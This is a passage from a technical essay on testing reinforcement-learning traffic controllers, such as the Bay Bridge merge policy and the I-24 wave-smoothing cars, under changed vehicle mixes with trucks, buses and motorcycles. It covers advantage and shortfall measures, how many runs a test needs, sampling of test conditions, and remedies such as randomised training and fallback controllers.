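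However, the simulated drivers behind the automated car are all identical. The fuel model in Lichtlé and colleagues' simulation describes a Toyota RAV4 on a flat road. At the same speed, a semi-trailer with the 15-tonne mass that Islam and colleagues used has ten times the kinetic energy of their 1.5-tonne car, so avoiding a stop saves far more fuel for the truck, but the reward counts both vehicles equally. The policy observes nothing behind it, so it could not drive differently when a truck follows, but training with some trucks among the followers might teach it to leave a larger gap in general.

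Trucks could also leave less of each wave for the automated cars to absorb. In one model that Piccoli reviews, a bus and an automated vehicle can both act as moving bottlenecks. A truck that accelerates gently and keeps a long gap may already absorb part of a wave, though a truck that starts late may make the next wave worse. Simulations with 24 identical followers can't show which effect is larger on I-24.

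### Fuel savings in simulation and on the road

Jang and colleagues tested the deployed controller in simulation with two versions of the speed planner. In traffic with a stop-and-go wave, fuel use was 17% lower than with human drivers alone under one version and 23% lower under the other, while throughput rose by 2% to 3%. In free-flowing traffic there were no waves to remove, and fuel use hardly changed.

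Those results don't cover drivers who cut in, so Lichtlé and colleagues tested the acceleration version with a model of lane changing fitted to I-24 data. At a penetration rate of 4%, the average gain in miles per gallon over the six test trips fell from 11.1% to 9.2%. On one trip with strong waves it fell from 17% to 8%, while on the two trips with the smallest gains it rose. The controller had trained without lane changing, yet it coped better than the Bay Bridge policies did. Its task is easier in this respect, because a driver who cuts in takes up some of the gap, but slowing down smoothly still serves its purpose.

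The most detailed result from the road is still from Hayat and colleagues, who designed their controller by hand. For the learned controller, *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by Berkeley's AI researchers, reports weaker traffic waves and energy savings of about 15% to 20% around the controlled cars.

That saving is above the project's goal of at least 10%, but it applies to traffic near the cars, while the goal applied to the whole highway. The simulations assumed that 4% of vehicles are automated. In the first hour of Zhang and colleagues' training scenario, 7,400 vehicles an hour pass in one direction. At that flow, 4% is 296 vehicles an hour, so each of the 100 cars would have to pass about three times an hour to reach that rate across all lanes.

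According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the project's estimates of energy savings in the field also rely heavily on formulas that convert a vehicle's movements into fuel use. The project set out to quantify energy use for various vehicle types, so it should be possible to calculate the savings for cars and trucks separately, but the 15% to 20% figure does not distinguish between them.

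A difference in truck share could look like an effect of control. Suppose a truck burns five times as much fuel per mile as a car. If 12% of vehicles are trucks, average fuel use per mile is 1.48 times a car's. At 8% it is 1.32 times, or 11% less, although every vehicle drives as before. A comparison between traffic near the controlled cars and traffic elsewhere therefore has to allow for vehicle type, particularly if the controlled cars tended to use lanes with few trucks.

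The 100-car test has ended, and most of the cars went back to their manufacturers. Research on it continued to appear, including the final version of the controller study by Jang, Lichtle and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening* (2025). The speed-limit system was still running in March 2025. Its developers would like some automated vehicles to follow the posted limits, so that the drivers behind them have to slow down too.

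## How to test a controller against a changed vehicle mix

A test's result can depend heavily on which test case researchers choose. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared six traffic signal controllers at 164 intersections in Salt Lake City. Four use reinforcement learning, and the other two are max pressure and a fixed signal plan with tuned timings. The learned method IPPO caused 0.84 times as much delay as an untuned fixed plan at a single intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany, taken from a standard benchmark. Across the Salt Lake City intersections, weighted by how common each kind is, it caused 1.7 times as much, the worst result of the six. Max pressure and the tuned plan beat all four learned methods.

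Jayawardana and colleagues call this problem task underspecification. "Control a traffic signal" describes a family of tasks, and a few of them may not represent the rest. The intersections in their study differ in number of lanes, speed limit, lane length, inflow and turning lanes. Vehicle mix is not among these factors, but it could be added.

Learned controllers have the same problem outside traffic. Four learning algorithms all got a perfect score on the standard version of cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The researchers then made 576 versions by varying gravity, the masses, the pole's length and the strength of the push, and the best algorithm fully solved only 61% of them.

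For each method, the researchers trained a separate policy at every intersection. Their results therefore show how reliably a training method works across the family of intersections, but not how well a single trained policy performs after a change. The researchers also caution against reading the results as evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic signals. A test of the Bay Bridge controller has to check both whether training still works when the traffic includes trucks and whether a policy trained among cars still works in that traffic.

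### Recent transfer tests

Several newer studies of city traffic test an already trained policy under new conditions. Braun (2026), in *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks*, trained a policy on simulated street grids where it controlled every intersection. On a larger grid than any in training, the policy let through 4% to 14% more traffic than max pressure. When Braun removed half or three-quarters of the signals, the policy did worse relative to max pressure.

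Braun also trained a policy on smaller grids with signals at half the intersections. At that coverage, it let through 29 fewer vehicles an hour than max pressure, which is well within the margin of error. With signals at three-quarters of the intersections, it let through 104 fewer, a difference too large to be chance. The comparison has a flaw, though, because the learned policy made a decision every 5 seconds and max pressure every 10.

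In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five learned designs. Most performed about the same when the researchers shifted each vehicle's departure by up to a minute. Only three could run when moved from a Manhattan network to one in Los Angeles, and their travel times rose by an average of 52%, 21% and 2%. Even the design with the 2% increase had longer travel times in 72% of its transfers.

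Xie and colleagues then had a language model write short, readable scoring rules that imitate the learned policies. When they moved both to new networks, the rules did at least as well as the original policies in 84% to 91% of cases. But the original policies often performed worse after the move, so, as the researchers point out, matching or beating them does not show that the rules control the new network well. A comparison with max pressure or with a policy trained on the new network would have been more informative.

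*Origin-Destination Pattern Effects on Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied where traffic was heading in a network of 14 intersections. Automated vehicles managed two intersections and signals managed the rest. The researchers tried eight traffic patterns with four proportions of automated vehicles, apparently with a new policy for each, and concluded that this kind of control remains feasible when traffic patterns change. But only 4 of the 32 combinations produced shorter waits than using signals at all 14 intersections.

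Traffic with many trucks is harder for any controller, so a longer wait doesn't by itself show that a particular controller handles trucks badly. Their results also illustrate this problem, with a change in traffic direction rather than vehicle mix. When traffic was spread evenly instead of running 70% north–south, the average wait fell from 14.7 seconds to 5.1 with every vehicle automated, and from 11.8 seconds to 2.4 with signals everywhere. Even traffic was easier for both, and the wait with automated vehicles was almost 3 seconds longer than with signals in both patterns.

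### Five controllers in the same traffic

A test of the bridge controller should therefore compare five cases in each vehicle mix:

- no control, where the automated vehicles drive like the human drivers around them;
- a controller that involves no learning, such as ALINEA's traffic lights;
- the car-trained policy, with no further training;
- a specialist policy, trained in the mix under test;
- a policy given randomised training, with a new vehicle mix drawn for each run.

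The test should include ALINEA both with its car settings and retuned for the mix, because its target vehicle count for the merge should be lower in traffic with trucks. Running it with the car settings shows whether a simple rule is more or less sensitive to the change in mix than the car-trained policy. An operator could retune ALINEA in an afternoon, so the retuned version shows how well the operator could do without a learned policy.

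The three learned policies need the same training time and number of training runs. A weak specialist, meaning a policy trained for the test traffic, makes the car-trained policy look robust. In one test by Taschin and colleagues, which used real traffic counts from Orem, Utah, journeys took 82 seconds under a policy trained for that traffic and 71 seconds under one trained for other traffic. Researchers should therefore train each specialist several times and select the best version using different traffic from the final test.

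All five controllers also need to be tested on the same traffic. The simplest way is to list every vehicle's type, lane, arrival time and driver characteristics in advance, and replay that list for each controller. Setting the same random seed may not be enough, because once two controllers act differently, the simulator can use its random numbers in a different order and generate different traffic.

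The test should also use the exact policy that would run on the road. During training, many policies choose actions partly at random, and engineers may prefer to switch this randomness off before deployment. In Braun's city simulations, switching it off reduced throughput by about 5%, from 3,346 to 3,183 vehicles an hour.

### Advantage and shortfall

Two differences summarise how the car-trained policy performs in a vehicle mix m. If F is the average outflow under each controller, then

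advantage(m) = F(car-trained, m) − F(no control, m)

shortfall(m) = F(specialist, m) − F(car-trained, m).

The hypothetical figures below, in vehicles per hour, show why both are necessary. Cases A and B are two possible outcomes of the same test with trucks.

| | All cars | With trucks, case A | With trucks, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1,550 | 1,370 | 1,520 |
| Car-trained policy | 1,860 | 1,640 | 1,640 |
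| Specialist | 1,860 | 1,660 | 1,820 |
| Advantage | 310 | 270 | 120 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 20 | 180 |

In both cases, the car-trained policy's outflow falls by 220 vehicles an hour, or 12%. In case A, almost all of the fall occurs because trucks reduce the road's capacity under any controller, and retraining would recover only 20 vehicles an hour. In case B, the road could carry nearly as much as before, but the policy manages the trucks badly. If a study reported only the 12% fall, readers couldn't tell which case applied.

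An operator needs the advantage to decide whether to switch the policy on, and the shortfall to decide whether to retrain it. If both are small, even a specialist can do little in that mix, perhaps because there are so many trucks that the merge jams whatever the automated vehicles do. A negative advantage means the policy makes traffic worse, and should rule out using it in that mix however well it does among cars.

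The same subtraction works for the other two controllers. If ALINEA beats the car-trained policy in every mix with more than 5% trucks, the operator has a good reason to install traffic lights. If the policy with randomised training performs nearly as well as the specialist in every mix, the operator doesn't need to maintain a separate policy for each mix.

### Which vehicle mixes to test

A full test might use these values:

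| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Trucks | 0%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Buses | 0%, 1%, 3%, 6% |
| Motorcycles | 0%, 5%, 15%, 30% |
| Order of arrival | random, in convoys |
| Penetration rate | 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% |
| Lane changing | off, on |
| Demand | same number of vehicles, same load |

Cars make up 44% of even the most varied mix, so all the automated vehicles can be cars at every penetration rate. The researchers don't have to change the mix to fit them in, whereas Islam and colleagues changed theirs at high automation rates.

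It makes sense to vary one vehicle type at a time before testing combinations, because the results are easy to interpret and errors can cancel out in a combination. For example, a policy that counts all vehicles equally lets in too many trucks and too few motorcycles. If a truck counts as 2.0 cars and a motorcycle as 0.4, two cars, three trucks and five motorcycles are equivalent to ten cars. The policy's count of ten would be right by accident, and a test of that mix alone would miss both errors.

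Convoys matter because a metered merge fills up one group at a time. The simulator can create them by making each vehicle's type depend on the type of the vehicle ahead. Suppose 10% of vehicles are trucks, and the vehicle behind a truck is another truck half the time. To keep the overall share at 10%, the vehicle behind a car must be a truck 5.6% of the time. Trucks then arrive in runs of two on average, compared with 1.1 in random order, and the standard deviation of the number of trucks over long stretches is about 1.6 times as large. The average load is the same as in random order, so any further loss in performance comes from the clustering.

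Researchers need to test the changed mix at two inflows because a truck adds more load than a car. If each truck counts as two cars, 2,400 vehicles an hour with 10% trucks load the road like 2,640 cars. Keeping the inflow at 2,400 shows what would happen if trucks replaced some of the cars. Lowering it to about 2,180 keeps the load constant and comes closer to isolating the policy's response to the trucks. Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, used a similar method to compare a network of 3 intersections with one of 30. They adjusted the arrivals until both networks had about the same average queue, then doubled demand in each. At the bridge, researchers could repeat the original search for each mix to find the inflow at which the uncontrolled road jams.

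Shi and colleagues also found that one change can magnify another. A policy trained on the small network lost more performance from failed sensors and from the doubled demand when it ran on the large network. The share of trucks and the penetration rate probably interact at the bridge too. With 10% trucks, there are two trucks for every automated vehicle at a penetration rate of 5%, but one truck for every four automated vehicles at 40%. At the low rate, each automated vehicle has more trucks behind it and fewer chances to correct a mistake. Lane changing could help or hurt, since it lets drivers pass both slow trucks and the automated vehicles.

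The tests should include some conditions that were left out of the randomised training, unlike in the Bay Bridge study, where every penetration rate tested was inside the training range. Researchers could train with up to 10% trucks and test with 20%, or leave a whole vehicle type out of training. A city bus would be an easy test, because in SUMO both its length and its acceleration lie between those of a truck and a semi-trailer. A coach is a harder test because it is 14 metres long but accelerates faster than any of the trucks. A policy that has learned to treat every long vehicle as slow to start will therefore hold traffic back too long.

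### What to record

A policy can increase outflow while making some vehicles wait longer, so outflow alone is not enough to judge it. In Braun's simulations at the highest demand, the learned policy let through 14% more vehicles than max pressure, but waiting per metre of road was 34% higher. At the bridge, researchers should report the average wait for each vehicle type and its share of departures. If trucks make up 10% of arrivals and 7% of departures, the policy is leaving trucks in the queue.

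Those averages have to include vehicles that never reach the merge. The main Bay Bridge tests used an inflow of 3,500 vehicles an hour, and the best policy let through 2,034, so about 400 vehicles joined the queue in 1,000 seconds. That many stationary cars would fill roughly 760 metres of a four-lane road, and a mix with trucks would fill more. Once the queue reaches the start of the simulated road, further vehicles wait outside it, and many statistics omit them. A controller could then seem to reduce waiting by making more vehicles wait outside the road. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* avoids this by counting the delay of vehicles that congestion keeps from entering.

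Calculating how many people get through requires assumptions about how full the buses and cars are. Researchers should publish these assumptions and show whether the ranking of the controllers changes when buses carry 10 people instead of 40.

A run without collisions is weak evidence that a policy is safe, because the Krauss model is built to keep each vehicle at a safe speed. The measures from *EnduRL*, time to collision and the braking needed to avoid a crash, are more useful if researchers compare the braking with each vehicle's limit. For example, braking at 4.2 m/s² is within the limit of SUMO's default car but beyond that of its trucks.

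Averages also hide bad days, so each controller's results should include its worst 5% of runs, the longest wait for any bus, and the share of runs in which the merge jammed. To summarise many conditions, Jayawardana and colleagues recommend a performance profile, a curve showing the share of conditions in which a controller kept delay below each level. If one controller's curve is higher at every level, that controller is the better choice however the operator weighs good days against bad ones. If the curves cross, one controller may be better on ordinary days and the other in the worst traffic.

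### How many runs are enough

Replaying the same traffic for every controller also reduces the number of runs. If outflow varies between runs with a standard deviation σ, and two controllers' outflows in the same traffic have a correlation ρ, then the difference between them has a standard deviation of

σ √(2(1 − ρ)).

The outflows in the Bay Bridge study varied by about 80 vehicles an hour or more at a penetration rate of 5%. With σ = 80, it takes about 123 runs per controller to measure a difference to within 20 vehicles an hour with 95% confidence if the controllers are tested on different traffic. If they are tested on the same traffic and the correlation ρ is 0.6, about 49 runs per controller are enough. The 0.6 is a guess, and researchers would have to estimate the correlation from a few trial runs.

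Braun's data suggest that testing policies in the same traffic makes comparisons much more precise. Three separately trained policies ran in the same six sets of traffic. Each policy's throughput varied between runs with a standard deviation of 121 to 168 vehicles an hour, but the policies' averages differed by only 9 to 23. If each policy had run in its own traffic, chance alone would have spread the averages by about 50 to 70. Having too few runs also makes comparisons less precise. With signals at every intersection of the smaller grid, Braun had only three pairs of runs, and the interval around the difference was plus or minus 345 vehicles an hour, compared with about plus or minus 40 to 55 at the other coverage levels, which had fifteen pairs each.

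Averages for rare vehicles need many more runs, as the intersection study with one truck per run showed. At the bridge, an outflow of 2,000 vehicles an hour means about 280 leave during a 500-second measurement. If 1% are trucks, there are fewer than three per run, and observing 200 takes 72 runs. If waits have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, 200 trucks give an average accurate to about 8 seconds. But trucks in the same run often wait in the same jam, so they add less information than trucks in separate runs.

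Researchers can get more from each run by taking a saved list of vehicles, changing one car into a truck, and running both versions. Comparing the results shows how long the truck waited relative to the car it replaced, and how much it delayed everyone else. Repeating this at a few hundred random positions in the list would measure the effect of a rare vehicle type without waiting for one to turn up.

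Rare failures are harder to detect. If a policy causes a severe jam in 1% of runs, 50 runs have a 61% chance of containing none. A 95% chance of observing at least one requires 299 runs. Supporting a claim that a controller never fails in some vehicle mix therefore requires hundreds of runs in that mix.

### Sampling the grid

The values in the table of conditions combine into 80 vehicle mixes and 2,560 conditions in total. Testing each of the five controllers 50 times in every condition would take 640,000 runs. If a run takes a minute, that is about 10,700 hours of computing, or four and a half days on 100 processors, which a well-equipped laboratory could manage.

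Training the specialists takes the most time. The grid requires 640 of them, even if each one covers both orders of arrival and both levels of demand. At the 20 to 30 hours per policy that Islam and colleagues needed, training each specialist once would take about 16,000 hours, and training each one 35 times, as in the Bay Bridge study, would take 560,000. A sensible compromise is to measure the advantage in many conditions and the shortfall in perhaps 20 carefully chosen ones.

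Jayawardana and colleagues tested ways of choosing such a sample. The best one used the k-means algorithm to group conditions with similar features into clusters. The researchers then tested the condition closest to the centre of each cluster and gave it the weight of the whole cluster. This was usually more accurate than random sampling, but the estimates became reasonably accurate only when the sample was about half the size of the family, so sampling avoided only about half of the tests.

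For vehicle mixes, the choice of features matters a lot. Taschin and colleagues measure how far test traffic is from training traffic with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i)),

where P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of traffic making movement i in training and in the test. MetaLight, the existing adaptable method that they evaluated, did about equally well up to a distance of 0.12 and noticeably worse at the largest distances. Vehicle shares could replace movement shares in the formula. After training with cars only, however, the distance depends only on the share of cars in the test. Traffic with 12% semi-trailers and traffic with 12% motorcycles would both be at a distance of 0.128, although they affect a merge in opposite ways. It would be better to cluster mixes by physical features, such as the average space a vehicle needs in the queue and the average time it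 takes to clear the merge.

Clustering also works badly near a threshold. Mixes with 4% and 6% trucks look almost identical, but traffic may flow freely with one and jam with the other. A good plan would use about half of the computing for clusters and the rest for conditions where the advantage was close to zero in the first results.

The weights have to reflect the road's actual traffic. Jayawardana and colleagues weighted each intersection by how common its type is in the city. At the bridge, each mix should be weighted by the hours it occurs while the merge is close to jamming, so a mix that occurs mainly at three in the morning can have a weight near zero.

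### What the simulator can't settle

All five controllers run in the same simulator, so some of its errors cancel out. For example, overstating every outflow by 100 vehicles an hour wouldn't change the advantage or the shortfall. Errors in how trucks start and follow other vehicles don't cancel out. If simulated trucks pull away too quickly, a policy that releases traffic too early does less harm than it would on the road, and the measured shortfall is too small. SUMO's default trucks probably bias the results in this direction.

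One check is to compare the uncontrolled simulation with detector data from a real merge. As the truck share rises, outflow should fall about as much in the simulation as on the road. Another check is to repeat part of the test with a different car-following model. The driver model may be one reason the two versions of the Bay Bridge road jammed at such different inflows. If the car-trained policy's advantage is positive with one driver model and negative with the other, the result mainly reflects the simulator.

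A trial on live data, like the one before the speed-limit launch on Interstate 24, can show whether the policy's observations on the real road stay within the range covered by the tests. It can't measure the policy's advantage, because the policy isn't controlling traffic. To measure that, an operator could choose at random each morning between no control, ALINEA and the learned policy, and record the vehicle mix as well as the outflow. Days differ in weather, demand and accidents, so this would take months.

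### Remedies

If the shortfall is large, the first step depends on how well the policy trained on randomised mixes performs. If it performs nearly as well as the specialists, the operator can use it. If it performs much worse, it probably cannot distinguish between the mixes and so applies a compromise to all of them.

There is good evidence for randomised training in signal control, though not yet for vehicle mix. In *TransferLight*, Schmidt, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on randomly generated road networks with random patterns of departures, then tested it on real networks not used in training. On a network of eight intersections in Cologne, the policy did better than CoLight, a learned controller that had trained on that network.

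*TransferLight* treats every vehicle as a point. It divides each lane into short segments and counts the vehicles per metre, so two cars and two semi-trailers in a 50-metre segment produce the same value. Giving the policy the share of each segment that vehicles cover would be a small change and would add information about length. Two cars would then register as 20% and two semi-trailers as 66%.

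The bridge controller could similarly replace its count of vehicles in the merge with the total queue space they need, divided by the 7.5 metres a car needs. A semi-trailer would then count as 2.5 cars and a motorcycle as 0.6. This corrects the error in space but only part of the error in time. For example, a coach would count as 2.2 cars and an ordinary truck as 1.3, although the truck takes longer to clear the merge. Adding the time that the last few groups took to clear would address both errors.

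New observations such as vehicle length help only if training includes the new vehicles, so length data should be combined with randomised training. If the simulation contains only 5-metre cars, the network can't learn how to respond to other lengths. Its response to a 16.5-metre vehicle would then be arbitrary, and the policy could become less robust than one without length data.

A policy could also estimate the mix from what it observes. *Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for networks of controllers in which a few hidden numbers capture how environments differ. The policy trains in several environments and receives those numbers as an input. In a new environment, the method estimates them from a short period of operation, then runs the policy with the estimates. At the bridge, the hidden number could be the truck share. The method suits a share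 that changes slowly over the morning, but a convoy would pass through the merge before the estimate reflected it.

Shi and colleagues combine two networks, one that estimates the average outcome of each action and one that estimates the whole range of outcomes. The combination performed better with missing data, new road networks and different traffic flows. They did not test it with different vehicle types, and if both networks were trained only on car traffic, they could easily have the same errors with trucks.

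A more cautious approach limits what the policy can decide. Zhu and Tan's controller scores each possible green phase with two versions of max pressure, one based on queues and the other on travel times. The learned policy only sets the weight of each score, in steps of a quarter. Max pressure's stability guarantee holds whatever weights the policy chooses. In a simulated network of 45 intersections, average delay was 163 seconds, compared with 175 for the best fixed weights. When the researchers moved the policy to a new network without retraining, delay was only 2.4% higher than under a policy trained there.

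The same idea could work at the bridge if the policy adjusted ALINEA's target count instead of each vehicle's acceleration. If the target were limited to between 6 and 10 vehicles, the metering rule would remain reasonable even if the policy chose poor targets within that range. This approach may perform worse than direct control when the traffic is all cars. The stability guarantee for traffic signals would not carry over to the bridge, and even at signals it doesn't prevent long delays.

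An engineer can adapt readable rules like those of Xie and colleagues to a changed vehicle mix by replacing the term that counts vehicles with one that measures length, but a neural network has no such term to edit.

Finally, the operator can keep a fallback controller for traffic that the policy can't handle. Zhu and Tan's controller has one for missing data. If only queue data or only travel-time data are available, a fixed rule bypasses the learned weights and uses the version of max pressure that works with the available data. A similar rule for vehicle mix could switch to ALINEA whenever the truck share exceeds the highest level at which the policy passed its tests.

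The trigger for that switch should come from detectors far enough upstream to measure the trucks before they reach the merge. A drop in outflow would be the easiest trigger, but it comes only after the merge has jammed, and turning the policy off then would not clear the jam. The upstream detectors will sometimes be wrong, and each switch may disturb traffic, so the five-way comparison should include the policy, the trigger and the fallback together as one controller.
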